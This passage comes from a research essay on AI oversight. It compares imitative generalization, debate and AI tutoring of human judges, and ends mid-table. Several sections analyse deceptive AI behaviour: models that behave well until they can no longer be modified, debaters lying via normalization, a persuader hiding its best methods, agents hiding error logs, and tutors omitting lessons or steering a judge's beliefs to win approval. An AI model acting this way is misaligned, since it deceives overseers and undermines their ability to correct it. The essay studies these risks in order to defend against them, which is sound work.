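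That check assumes that the snow detector is labelled correctly. If it is labelled "thick white fur", its connection to the husky detector looks reasonable. To find the mistake, people would have to look at what drives the supposed fur detector, and perhaps at what drives those parts in turn, until they reached the pixels. They could then notice that the detector responds to the ground around the dog, but they would have no such independent view of the input if the network worked on proteins instead of photographs. Barnes accepts that it isn't clear what kind of weights and notes would let a person judge a network's plausibility or access all of its knowledge.

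### Microscope AI

Barnes compares this form of z with Microscope AI, an idea that *Notes on learning the prior* credits to the researcher Chris Olah. In Barnes's paraphrase, developers train a network, examine what it has learned with interpretability tools and use what they find to help people do the task themselves. Because they never deploy the network, they don't release anything that resembles an agent, and they can inspect each concept before anyone relies on it. This gives them a chance to find out beforehand if a concept generalises badly or if part of the network is pursuing an objective of its own.

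Microscope AI starts with a trained network and then looks for an understandable account of it, whereas imitative generalization searches among understandable accounts from the start. If the network relies on snow, people using Microscope AI would discover the snow rule and could remove or ignore it, but they would still have to find a better one. In imitative generalization, people's low opinion of the snow rule counts against it during the search, so the search may arrive at a different network. The two approaches also differ in what developers release, since imitative generalization ends with a deployed model that imitates people who have used z.

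Learned priors and tutoring both require an account of the model's knowledge that people can understand. Barnes gives the OpenAI Microscope as an early example of such an account. It is a collection of visualisations of every significant neuron and layer in several image networks, and the team that built it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by playing with it. This evidence is encouraging but informal, and it comes from vision, where people need the least help. Barnes thought it was too early to say whether such tools let people use everything a network has learned.

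*Learning the smooth prior*, which Irving wrote in 2021 and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published in 2022, moves even further from a written guidebook. Irving says that nobody believes a wall of text is the right form for z, and he thinks z will likely be the weights of a network. The statements in z would then not exist anywhere until somebody asked for them. *Notes on learning the prior* asks whether imitative generalization would in that case reduce to a version of Microscope AI. Imitative generalization would still have one distinctive part, the score for how plausible people find z as a whole, and Irving's main concern is whether anyone can compute that score.

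### Scoring something that people see in small pieces

The objective needs a single number, log P(z), for everything in z. Irving thinks people might be able to give a probability for one statement about huskies, but he doesn't see how to combine many such answers. Suppose P(z) is the probability that all the statements in z are true. The probabilities of the individual statements aren't enough to determine it. If z contains a thousand independent statements, each with a probability of 99%, P(z) is about 0.004%. If the thousand statements all say the same thing in different words, P(z) is about 99%.

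Irving illustrates this with five sentences. Four say in different words that a husky is a big, fluffy dog that resembles or is related to a wolf, and the fifth says that tomatoes are usually red. If each has a probability of 0.9, the joint probability of the four husky sentences is also about 0.9, because they are true or false together. Adding the tomato sentence lowers it to about 0.8. Multiplying all five probabilities would give 0.59, which is far too low.

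Such an error could change which z wins. In the husky example, the wolf-like description had a log prior of −20, the snow rule had −30, and both fitted D equally well. If a guidebook gave the wolf-like description twice in different words, and the scoring treated the two versions as independent, its log prior would fall to −40 and the snow rule would win by 10.

Sorting the statements into groups and counting each group once may not solve the problem. A network that generates sentences can move gradually from one sentence to another, even if they have nothing in common, so there may be no point at which the husky group ends. *Notes on learning the prior* cites an experiment in which Bowman and colleagues did this with a real network. The sentences in between were almost always grammatical, and neighbouring ones often shared a topic. Halfway along one path, however, the network produced "i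 can't do it" and then "i can do it". If z contains both, it contradicts itself and P(z) is zero. Attaching a probability to each statement would avoid this, but would make P(z) even harder to calculate.

#### Judging a few statements at a time

People cope with large bodies of claims by considering a few at a time. Irving hopes that this could be enough. His *n*-way assumption is that P(z) can be computed from the probabilities of all groups of *n* statements, though he admits that he can't say how.

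The assumption is false if taken literally, as *Notes on learning the prior* shows with a four-sided die. A slightly altered version of its example works even when the judge also knows the probability of each single statement. It uses three statements about one roll: the result is 1 or 2, it is 1 or 3, and it is 2 or 3. Each statement has a probability of 1/2 and each pair has a probability of 1/4, but the three can never all be true. If the last statement is changed to "it is 1 or 4", these probabilities stay the same, but all three statements are true whenever the result is 1, which happens a quarter of the time. A judge who looked at no more than two statements at once could not tell the two cases apart. A dishonest debater could therefore cite the probabilities of the pairs as evidence that the impossible combination was quite likely.

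Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought ordinary debate could handle the problem. In an example from his exchange with Irving, one debater claims that P(z) is 10⁻³⁰, the product of 10⁻¹³ for the first half of z and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The opponent accepts the figure for the first half but puts the second at 10⁻¹¹. They divide the second half and repeat the process until they disagree about a single sentence, which takes about 20 rounds if z has a million sentences. The judge then has to say how probable that sentence is, given all the others. If the sentence is "a husky is a type of dog", a debater can say that its probability is 0.99 and that nothing else in z affects it.

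Irving objected that a judge who looks at only one or two statements is already relying on the *n*-way assumption. Shah replied that the judge could hear further debate, in which both sides quote from the rest of z. Irving did not know what such a debate would look like or whether a person could judge it, which he took as evidence that a suitable method might not exist, or would at least take work to find. The husky sentence is an easy case because almost nothing else bears on it. If the dispute is over whether part of a protein will stay rigid, and a thousand other statements each make that slightly more or less likely, no short quotation will settle it.

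Shah also expected that if the *n*-way assumption is only approximately true, sufficiently intelligent debaters will find false arguments that exploit its inaccuracies. Irving replied that this does not follow, because some numerical algorithms keep the effect of rounding errors within a fixed bound for every input, and no amount of intelligence will find an input that exceeds it. Safety margins could therefore work, but only if researchers understood how the assumption fails well enough to know how wide to make them, and Irving had no such bound for human judgements of plausibility.

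He returned to this point in a comment on *Notes on learning the prior*, writing that if part of what a model knows is statistical, he did not see how anyone could communicate it to people without some simplifying assumption. He saw two ways this could still be safe. Probabilities calculated under the assumption might be close enough to what the model knows for safety margins to cover the difference. Or methods for eliciting latent knowledge might succeed, and developers could restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

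#### Consistency across separate debates

Irving initially suspected that the best version of learning the prior would turn into debate with cross-examination, where a debater can question separate copies of the opponent and point out contradictions. He became less sure because debate is local, so it can miss contradictions between separate debates. He gives an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, though he doesn't vouch for the economics. Cowen argues that economic stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic, and higher minimum wages only if it is inelastic. An AI system could recommend stimulus in one debate and higher minimum wages in another, and be consistent within each. If both questions came up in the same debate, an opponent could expose the contradiction by asking whether supply is elastic.

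Probabilities allow a similar trick, which Irving calls lying via normalization. Suppose there are 1,000 rival explanations for an event and only one can be true. The debater assigns a probability of 1% to whichever explanation comes up. Each answer seems plausible on its own, but together they add up to 1,000%, which nobody would notice in a debate about one explanation. Learning the prior has to estimate the total, so it would sample explanations from the whole range, find that the average probability is ten times too high, and train the model to lower it. This would catch errors that debate alone would miss, if researchers can work out the details.

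Hubinger suggested adding some of this to debate by letting debaters point out that the first debater would have said something inconsistent if asked a different question. The opponent of stimulus could then bring up minimum wages. But somebody still has to find the inconsistency and show it to a person. Hubinger notes that a related proposal, AI safety via market making, cannot correct an inconsistency that is too spread out to show to a human.

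### Failures too rare to appear in training

Even with a good z, developers have tested only the final model's average performance. Kokotajlo's model gives a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N). The probability that it gives none in N training questions is (1 − 1/(10N))ᴺ, or about e^(−0.1) = 90%, and the probability that it gives at least one in the next 10N questions is about 1 − e^(−1) = 63%. The model therefore has about a 57% chance of passing training and then causing a catastrophe.

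Training would hardly discourage this behaviour. If the score is the log-probability that the model gives to the human answers, reserving a probability of 1/(10N) for a different answer to each question lowers the total score over the training set by about 0.1. Being 90% sure of a single correct answer, instead of certain, lowers it by about as much. More labels help only slowly. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophic answer, developers would need about 30N human-labelled questions, three times as many as they want the model to answer.

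Christiano conceded that a robustness problem remains even with z, but replied that z at least lets people tell good answers from bad ones. This seems a fair defence of the scheme's purpose, though it depends on z being good enough for people to recognise a catastrophic answer.

The calculation also assumes that catastrophic answers come at random. *Notes on learning the prior* points out that real data never come from one fixed source, and that a model might track the date or notice when developers can no longer modify it. If it gave catastrophic answers only after that point, it would pass training however many labels developers collected. Shah had similarly argued in a newsletter that a system that developers reward for generalising as people do may still have other goals, and answer as people would only because doing so serves those goals.

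Another reader of Christiano's post worried about the search for z itself, because the networks that carry it out may have the same untrustworthy prior that Christiano wanted to replace. If such a network contained an agent with its own goals, that agent would have a reason to favour a z that looked safe but gave it influence later. People's judgements of z are supposed to prevent this, but a large z is difficult to score.

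### Competing with direct training

Developers could instead train a network directly on D. Christiano says the search for z must be nearly as easy as this to be competitive, but he lists several reasons to expect it to be harder. Finding z may be much harder than fitting a network. A model that predicts people's answers given any z has more to learn than one that only predicts answers, although it needs to be accurate only for texts close to the current z. Training this model while z keeps changing may add further problems. Christiano also wants the forecasts to be at least as accurate as those of a directly trained network on questions like those in D.

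If developers build the annotated network from a network trained on D, they must complete direct training before they write the first note. They then have to adjust the weights and notes together, collect judgements of plausibility and have people use z to label part of D\*. If each of these labels took three hours of consulting z, 10,000 labels would take 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work for one person. Developers would also need new labels for a new kind of question.

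In 2020 Christiano was fairly optimistic about the machine-learning problems, because he expected researchers to solve concrete problems of this sort unless they were impossible. But he also wrote that his post was nowhere near a convincing argument that the scheme was feasible, and that one of the technical problems could still rule it out. His later view makes the target clearer, because a directly trained network shows how much z has to contain, but it doesn't make z any easier to read.

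Irving doubted that amplification or debate could in practice reproduce the full structure of what a network has learned. He thought a system would need a way to stop and admit uncertainty on questions that people cannot resolve, and hoped that enough other questions would be resolvable to make this acceptable. Whether it is acceptable depends on which questions people cannot resolve. If they include how a new protein will fold, a laboratory that uses the directly trained network will get a prediction, while one that uses z will learn only that the answer is uncertain.

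## Arguments for and against teaching the overseer directly

With tutoring, nobody has to search for z or score its plausibility. A model trained on D already has the knowledge, and it only has to teach a judge what she needs for one kind of decision. But the judge then depends on being taught by the model whose work she has to assess.

### Tutoring as an oversight step

Suppose a biologist has to decide whether her laboratory should make a protein that an AI system designed. The system first tests her predictions about how some well-studied proteins behave, and they are wrong whenever one part of the chain presses against another. It then gives her examples, exercises and corrections on such cases. Afterwards, the developers switch the tutor off and give her a transfer test on proteins that are new to her but whose behaviour other laboratories have measured. If she passes, she evaluates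 the design. Otherwise, the lessons continue or the developers disregard her verdict.

Without the test, it would be hard to tell tutoring from attaching an explanation to an answer. An explanation might convince the biologist that this design is good without making her better at judging the next one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that giving useful help to judges who see the output of a mostly correct AI system is "non-trivial". Somebody other than the tutor has to choose the test cases and know the outcomes. Even then, the result applies only to cases like those in the test. For example, labellers whose tutor had taught them the snow rule would pass a test on more photographs from D.

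Imitative generalization faces the same difficulty, but there people choose z based on how well it fits D and how plausible they find it. A tutor chooses its own lessons, guided by whatever its training rewarded, and may choose different ones for each judge. The judge can reject a lesson that seems absurd, but she can't compare the lessons she gets with the ones the tutor didn't give. The lessons may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer, whereas in imitative generalization the answers are based on z.

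The freedom to choose lessons is also the main argument for tutoring. A tutor can skip what the judge knows, try a second explanation when the first one fails, and use practice to build skills that no guidebook could put into words. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) provides some evidence that AI tutoring carries over to new material. In its trial in UK classrooms, pupils who had help from an AI tutor got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time, against 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone. Tutoring may also take little time per evaluation if lessons can be reused. Twenty hours of lessons that prepare a judge for 1,000 evaluations add just over a minute to each. If every new protein needed its own twenty hours, tutoring would take far longer than looking things up in z.

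### Having AI improve human understanding

ARC's 2021 report examines teaching as one of several ways to get honest answers from a model. In its running example, an AI system called the SmartVault operates a building's machinery to protect a diamond. One part predicts what the cameras will show, and another, the reporter, answers questions about what is really happening. ARC looks for a solution through a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes a situation in which that method would fail. The situation has to be plausible but needn't be likely, because ARC wants a method that works however capable the model becomes.

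The builder first suggests that a person should operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what happened. An operator who has hidden a theft by exploiting a software vulnerability knows that the footage is false, even when an observer who has only thought of other vulnerabilities does not. These labels are better than an observer's, but they cover only tricks that people can think of. A reporter that checks for all of those tricks would fit every label but still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

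The next proposal is to teach people such facts, with AI assistants helping them do what ARC loosely calls "doing science", which includes reading, weighing arguments and running experiments. A better-informed operator could then carry out the transistor attack during training and label it correctly, and a reporter limited to what people originally knew would get that case wrong. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and do their best.

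ARC's breaker replies that gradient descent may be more efficient than science, because people extend their understanding only through changes they can follow. In ARC's example, a model that can break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does could well cost much more to train than a more powerful successor to AlphaFold. ARC wants a method that adds only a little to the cost of training the original system, so the assistants might run out of budget before teaching people all of the SmartVault's knowledge. A reporter limited to what people had learned by then would pass every check.

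In a footnote, ARC concedes that a builder might rebut this by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but ARC does not see how to show that.

The objection is mostly about the effort of discovery, and teaching usually takes less. Students learn calculus in a year or two, although mathematicians took many centuries to develop it. If the SmartVault already represents the fact about transistors in a form it can explain, the operator might learn it in an afternoon. But a network that predicts how proteins fold can't necessarily explain folding, and the AlphaFold comparison suggests that explaining is the hard part. Whether ARC's objection defeats tutoring therefore depends on how much extra training it takes to turn a good predictor into a good teacher. ARC offers an intuition about this but no measurement.

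#### Adopting the model's picture of the world

If people can't learn fast enough by their own methods, they could adopt what gradient descent found. ARC represents a person's understanding as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing direct dependencies. In ARC's account, imitative generalization searches for the change to this diagram that lets people predict best. The hope is that this change would add a better account of transistors and leave familiar variables such as "diamond" and "robber" alone.

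In the worst case, the best diagram has no such variables. People could use it to predict every pixel of the footage without being able to tell whether anyone had stolen the diamond. The diagram could also keep the word "diamond" but change what it refers to, which ARC considers worse if nobody notices.

An appendix to the report makes this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three rules. The imaginary people in the example can't see single cells, only the number of live cells in large blocks. From these counts they have learned to recognise objects, including one of size 5 that moves diagonally. The AI system's model contains only cells. Someone who took over that model would predict the counts very well, but they couldn't answer a question about the diagonal object without knowing which pattern of cells it corresponds to.

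Perhaps people could learn how the model's concepts correspond to their own by studying the model. ARC imagines that aliens hand us the code of the simulation we live in. Discovering the simulation's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might match its parts to everyday objects in a few years, and the right match might "click into place". ARC isn't satisfied with this because it wants to explain how people would know that a match was correct. A tutor could offer a translation that agrees with everything people can check but is wrong elsewhere, which is the problem ARC started with.

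The same applies to a tutor's transfer test. The biologist might learn to predict a new property of proteins perfectly, as the tutor defines it, without learning whether that property makes a protein dangerous to patients. The test would also have to cover what she cares about, such as harm to patients.

### Whether some concepts are out of reach

Debate is meant to work without teaching the overseer directly. The post *AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind*, by the company's main team for existential risk from AI, describes the goal as supervision close to what a human would give if they completely understood the AI's reasons. The actual judge doesn't need to understand them completely. In the post's comments, Rohin Shah, one of the team's leaders, defended this idea against a commenter called bhauth, and they ended up disagreeing about what people can learn.

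bhauth's example is an inventor with a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You tell your boss that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but your boss has never heard of the idea. The inventor plugs something in, the box produces a little electricity, and your boss is convinced. Shah replied that you could divide your claim into smaller ones, for instance that physicists have tested the conservation of energy many times and that the confirming results outweigh the others. The boss would only have to settle the claim that the debate ended on, without understanding the rest.

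bhauth doubted that this could work without concepts such as energy and entropy. No practical number of experiments rules out every possible machine unless an abstract principle connects them. Suppose the judge asks what energy is, and nobody can explain it to them. Shah answered that theories of debate at arbitrary scale usually rest on a universality assumption, which would rule out a judge who can never understand the concepts. He wasn't troubled by the possibility that the assumption is false. He didn't expect a gap so large that the judge couldn't grasp the debaters' concepts even with arbitrary amounts of time and explanation. bhauth objected that such gaps already cause trouble between people, and put one at "every 35 IQ points or so". Shah replied that arguments between people are far more limited in time and explanation than what he had in mind.

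bhauth gives no evidence for the figure of 35 points, and failed arguments between people mostly show what happens after hours or days of explanation. Shah's claim is about unlimited time, so no experiment could confirm it. The two views are also compatible. A judge might be able to learn a concept in forty years and never manage it in a month. Debate can tolerate this if the dispute seldom turns on the concept itself, but for a tutor with a month available, forty years is as bad as never. Tutoring therefore needs a stronger claim than the one Shah defended, namely that people can learn the relevant concepts in the time that a decision allows.

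bhauth had opened the exchange with a different worry, and Shah strongly agreed that it was a challenge. A feeling that something is unlikely, with no reason attached, can be more accurate than an explicit argument. A system that has to argue for everything it uses is then weaker than one that doesn't. Tutoring has some advantage over debate here, because practice with corrections can pass on a feel for likely cases. The judge would then be acting on a hunch that neither she nor anyone else could examine.

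#### Keeping the gap small

Shah added the condition that the gap between debaters and judge should stay relatively small. He would want to "bootstrap alignment", with each trusted system helping to oversee a slightly more capable one. Another commenter agreed that large gaps are dangerous and proposed making intermediate systems by adding controlled amounts of noise to a strong model's internal activity, with less noise at each step. A sceptic replied that abilities can change abruptly even when capability grows smoothly, so a small change to a model may still open a large gap.

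The role of tutoring depends on who judges each new AI system. If the previous system does, the two may stay close while the human falls further behind. If the human has to remain the judge, each system must teach her what is new before the next one arrives. She would then take many short courses, possibly faster than she can absorb them, and a mistake in an early one could affect how she judged everything after it.

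### A model that builds a picture of its user

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, describe a model that could do this kind of teaching. In agentic interpretability, a language model infers what its user knows and uses this, over a long conversation, to help the user understand the model. It may, for example, correct a misconception without being asked. It can represent the user's knowledge implicitly, as when it remembers that the user has never studied gravitational waves, or explicitly, as a map of what the user understands and finds confusing. Without such a representation, it would have to guess what to explain, or explain everything at length.

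The model's picture of the learner helps it choose the next lesson. Kim and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the tasks a learner can do with guidance but not yet alone. In their hypothetical example, a language-model version of the chess program AlphaZero talks to a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It sets puzzles just beyond the player's ability and gradually introduces a superhuman idea that they label "super\_chess\_37". The new name lets the player ask about the idea without mistaking it for a familiar one.

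Testers would show the player new positions and ask the player to predict the model's verdict on whether its concept applies to a given input and output. They would then compare these predictions with the model's actual verdicts. If nobody could obtain those verdicts, the testers would measure a practical result, such as whether the player's chess rating improves.

Passing the first test shows that a person understands the model, not that the model is right. A labeller who had learned a model's snow rule could predict its labels perfectly, even where they were wrong. An overseer could use this to foresee the mistake with huskies on grass, provided she also knew that breed doesn't depend on the ground. A chess rating does reflect whether the idea works, because it comes from games against other players.

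Kim and colleagues say that the method relies on a cooperative model and may not work for one that deceives successfully. Because conversation can miss important behaviour, they think inspecting the network's internals may be better for high-stakes uses. They suggest combining the two in "open-model surgery", where researchers would switch off or strengthen parts of the network while the model explains what is happening. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with the effects the researchers observed.

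An honest model may also be poor at teaching people about itself. Native speakers speak fluently but struggle to state the rules of their grammar, and models likewise have little insight into why they do well or badly. Teaching is also difficult to evaluate because the learner's replies shape the lesson, so no two conversations are alike. Kim and colleagues propose using language models as stand-in learners during development, though the final test has to involve people. Since a conversation leaves nothing for others to inspect, they also want the model to write a report at the end. Other experts could check the report for errors, but it would be the tutor's own account of what it had taught.

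### Assistants that investigate another model

Developers can also separate the teacher from the system under review by training specialised assistants to investigate that system and explain their findings to its overseer. The plan relies on questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, an assistant describes what makes a certain neuron active. A second model uses the description to predict the neuron's activity on various texts, and the assistant scores higher the closer these predictions are to the real activity. No person has to rate the description, so developers can generate huge amounts of practice material and, in effect, use computing power to produce understanding. They could judge the finished assistant by whether people who have consulted it can correctly answer questions about the other system.

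These assistants are rewarded for accuracy, so they are less worrying as teachers than a model that explains its own work. The accuracy check is imperfect, because a description can work better for the model making the predictions than for a human reader. Some questions that matter to overseers, such as whether a model is deliberately doing poor work on safety research, have no easy check. And if developers use the assistant's findings to train the model it describes, that model may learn to evade the assistant.

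An assistant could tell the biologist which features of a sequence led the network to its prediction, but she would still need to know whether those features determine how the protein folds. The assistant would be useful alongside a tutor because it could reveal that the model had relied on something left out of the lessons.

### Training people to resist manipulation

Lessons could also cover persuasion itself. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) proposes finding out how AI systems can mislead people and teaching overseers to recognise those techniques. In a secure environment, developers train a persuader AI to convince people of statements that the developers know to be true or false. An analyser AI studies the conversations and describes the persuader's techniques in terms people can understand. Narrower detector AIs learn to spot these techniques.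 Overseers take courses on the most dangerous ones, and tests then measure whether the courses made them harder to fool. The persuader tries again on people who have a detector's help, and the cycle repeats until no new techniques turn up.

The proposal distinguishes symmetric techniques, which work almost as well for falsehoods as for truths, from asymmetric ones, which work much better for truths. Once a detector can recognise asymmetric techniques, a persuader with a true claim has a reason to use them. A persuader with a false claim has to imitate them, so the outcome depends on whether imitation or detection improves faster. Developers deploy systems that have had no training in manipulation, together with detectors already trained on the latest tricks, and never deploy the persuader itself.

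Suppose a detector flags arguments that use a technique three times as common in false arguments as in true ones. If half of all arguments are false, a flag raises the probability that an argument is false from 50% to 75%. If only one in a hundred is false, a flag raises it from 1% to about 3%, so an overseer who rejected every flagged argument would mostly be rejecting true ones. She can use the flags to decide where to look more closely, but they can't replace knowledge of the subject.

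The proposal cites imitative generalization as similar, since both look for advice that people can understand and apply to new cases. It also lists many limits. Its author guesses that it might let people supervise systems trained with 100 times as much effective computing power as they otherwise could, but doubts that it would work for a vastly superhuman system. People may be unable to understand some techniques. Other techniques may depend on context, such as a misleading claim about code in an unfamiliar programming language. A misaligned persuader could deliberately perform badly so that people never see its best methods, and methods the research uncovers could leak before any defence is ready. Experiments with people also take time, which a developer with a three-month lead might not have.

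Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a detector could also miss manipulation by omission. An AI system can turn people against a group by never mentioning anything good about it, and no single text would contain a manipulative technique. The proposal's solution is to collect many outputs and check them for a statistical slant. A tutor could similarly mislead a student by leaving out a lesson. If the biologist's tutor taught her ten true things about proteins but omitted an eleventh that would have made her reject the design, a detector that read the whole course would find nothing wrong. Comparing many judges' courses might reveal the omission, but only to someone who already knew that the eleventh lesson existed.

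## What theory predicts of a tutor rewarded by the judge's approval

A tutor could omit the eleventh lesson without planning to. If developers reward it whenever the biologist approves its work, training alone may lead it to drop lessons that make her less likely to approve.

### The feedback loop

Suppose one model both teaches the biologist and designs proteins. It gives her a lesson, which changes her beliefs, and then shows her 100 designs. She approves some of them, and the training algorithm makes whatever preceded a high approval rate more likely. Let S(q, b) be the approval rate, where q stands for the quality of the designs and b for her beliefs. If training changes one of the model's weights, w, by a small amount, the approval rate changes in proportion to

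dS/dw = (∂S/∂q)(dq/dw) + (∂S/∂b)(db/dw).

The term with q is the gain from better designs. The term with b is the gain from beliefs that make the judge view the designs more favorably. The algorithm estimates the sum from her approvals without separating the two terms. If she approves 60 designs, the model can reach 70 by repairing ten of those she rejects, or by giving a lesson that stops her worrying about the flaw in those ten. Training reinforces both equally. The same happens if she rates the lessons themselves, because she rates them using the beliefs they have given her.

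The term with b can also reward good teaching. If a misconception had led her to reject ten sound designs, correcting it would raise the approval rate and improve her judgement. But if a true lesson shows her that eight designs she used to approve will fail, approval drops from 60 to 52, and training discourages the lesson unless the model also repairs those designs. Training on approval therefore encourages a tutor to teach truths that favour its designs and leave out those that count against them.

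Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general model of such loops. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step to collect reward, and add the person's cognitive state θ. This includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the agent, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. If the person rates every step as it happens, the agent maximises

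Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the action and θₜ is the person's cognitive state at that moment. The agent can increase this total by moving the person to a θ that gives higher ratings.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he initially doesn't want. The system loses 100 points for the first exposure, but it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who then awards 100 points for each further one. The system breaks even after two steps, so if training adds up reward over more than two, the best policy is to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than any policy could achieve without it, the system gets more total reward by causing the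 change whenever the horizon, the number of steps that count, is long enough.

Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. A system with a horizon of two steps would gain nothing by converting Bob, but it also couldn't learn to teach a concept that takes ten steps. A short horizon also encourages clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later. And if Bob rates the whole interaction at the end, even a one-step horizon rewards converting him, because the converted Bob does all the rating. Carroll and colleagues consider this last case similar to how language models are usually trained on human feedback, where people rate a response after reading it.

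This mathematics doesn't determine whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable if the same numbers are given a different story. Bob might hate the first week of a statistics course and later be glad of every lesson. Developers therefore need a criterion beyond the rewards to separate teaching from manipulation.

### A judge who reasons correctly

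*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that an interested party can make a judge approve more often even if the judge reasons without mistakes. In its main example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to carry out and must report the full result to a judge who knows how the investigation works. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and convicts if the result raises it to at least 0.5.

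We can apply the same numbers to the biologist. She starts out thinking each design has a 0.3 probability of working, and she approves a design if her estimate rises to at least 0.5. The tutor earns a point for each approval. It can teach her a check to apply to designs, and she knows how often the check gives each result for designs that work and for designs that don't.

Out of 100 designs, 30 work. She rejects all 100 without a lesson and approves the 30 that work if she is taught a perfect check. The tutor does best with a check that passes all 30 working designs and 30 of the other 70. Half of the 60 designs that pass work, so each has a probability of exactly 0.5 of working, and she approves all 60. She rejects the remaining 40, certain that they don't work.

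No other check can lead to more approvals. If she updates correctly, her probabilities must average 0.3 over all the designs, whatever the check. If more than 60 designs reached 0.5, the average would be above 0.3.

The tutor has told her nothing false, yet she approves 30 designs that don't work. After the lesson, she judges 70 designs correctly (the 30 working ones she approves and the 40 she rejects), the same number as when she knew nothing and rejected everything. The tutor, however, earns twice the reward it would have earned from a perfect check. An audit would be unlikely to find a problem, since her rejections are all correct and her approvals are wrong exactly as often as she expected.

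A judge who trusts the model from the start gives the tutor even less reason to teach. If her initial probability were 0.7, she would approve all 100 designs before any lesson. Teaching her a perfect check would reduce that to 70, so a tutor rewarded for approval should teach her nothing.

#### What the example assumes

The tutor and the biologist start with the same probabilities. The tutor chooses the check before it knows the result for any design, and it can't hide or alter a result afterwards. The biologist approves a design even when her probability is exactly at her threshold, but this makes little difference. If she needed a probability of 0.51, the tutor could still get almost 59 approvals. A trained tutor fits the assumption about choosing in advance fairly well, because its weights already determine how it will teach in each case.

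The limit of 60 depends on the model's most doubtful assumption, that the biologist knows the check's error rates. Kamenica (2019) describes the theory as dealing with decision-makers who understand how the information was generated, but someone with a knowledge gap may not know what a check misses. If the biologist wrongly believed that a check was perfect, the tutor could teach her one that every design passes, and she would approve all 100. The model also needs a complete list of the possible states of the world. In the discussion of *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist's forum post applying the theory to persuasive AI, one participant expects such a list to be impossible to write in most practical cases.

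#### Caution and graded scores

A more cautious judge reduces the damage without removing the tutor's advantage. Robertson studies a judge for whom a wrongful conviction weighs more than a just verdict, and finds that the prosecutor gains from persuasion even when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions. If the biologist required a 0.9 probability that a design works, the tutor could still win about 33 approvals, compared with 30 under a perfect check, but only about three of the approved designs would fail. Robertson adds that the prosecutor must not underestimate the judge's aversion. A tutor that expected a threshold of 0.5 would not raise the biologist's confidence in any design above 0.5, so a biologist who required 0.9 would reject them all.

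The tutor's gain depends on the judge having to say yes or no. If she reported her probability for each design and the tutor's reward were the average of those probabilities, it would earn 0.3 with every possible check. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that full disclosure is best for the tutor if its reward is a convex function of her belief, one that curves upwards, and that no disclosure is best if the function is concave. If the tutor earns the square of her probability, for example, it averages 0.09 without a lesson, 0.15 with the selective check and 0.30 with a perfect check. If it earns the square root, the averages are about 0.55, 0.42 and 0.30, so no lesson is best.

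Developers could therefore encourage disclosure by rewarding the tutor according to the square of the judge's approval, provided the judge updates correctly. If she doesn't, this would be dangerous, because the tutor would get the most reward by making her certain that every design works.

### A judge who sees only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's comparisons of a system's behaviour supply the reward. The judge in their model doesn't know how the AI system behaves and sees only some of the results. She forms a belief about what happened from what she saw, and rates the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF doesn't account for the difference between what she saw and what happened, so it maximises J_obs, how good the behaviour looks to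 her on average, when developers want it to maximise J, the behaviour's average true value.

Let E⁺ be the average amount by which she overrates the behaviour, counting zero whenever she doesn't, and let E⁻ be the average amount by which she underrates it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose no policy has both the highest J_obs and the highest J. The policy that looks best then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the policy that is best, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means the judge overrates it more, underrates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a system looks better because she overrates it more, and overjustification when a system corrects her underrating at the expense of the true value. They prove that the best-looking policy must show at least one of the two, assuming that what happens fully determines what she sees.

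Lang and colleagues give examples in which an AI agent installs software while the judge reads a log. In one, the agent can hide error messages. If the judge seldom suspects hidden errors when the log shows none, the agent earns the best ratings by hiding them. In another, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log by default. If the judge tends to assume that the agent skipped the installation, the agent earns better ratings by printing a long, detailed log that she would rather not have. Lang and colleagues also compare overjustification to a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but spends the whole hour explaining. The adviser learns more about the work, but the student gets less help with the next step.

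A tutor could inflate its performance by omitting a flaw, and overjustify by spending lesson time on the merits of its designs when the biologist needed to learn something else. It can also change how the judge interprets what she sees, for example by teaching her that an empty log is a good sign. These examples exclude that option because Lang and colleagues hold the judge's interpretation fixed and set aside systems that tell her directly what they have done.

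If the judge knew the policy exactly and were an ideal Bayesian reasoner, J_obs would equal J. This is consistent with the persuasion example, where the biologist, an ideal judge, approved 60 designs although only 30 worked. J_obs averages the judge's expectations, and the biologist's expectations averaged the correct 0.3 for every check. The tutor gained only when the biologist turned her expectations into yes-or-no verdicts.

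### Other ways to reward a tutor

The table uses the persuasion example to compare rewards. It assumes the same ideal judge, 100 designs of which 30 work, and a threshold of 0.5 unless another is given.

| Tutor's reward | Check that pays best | Designs she approves | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
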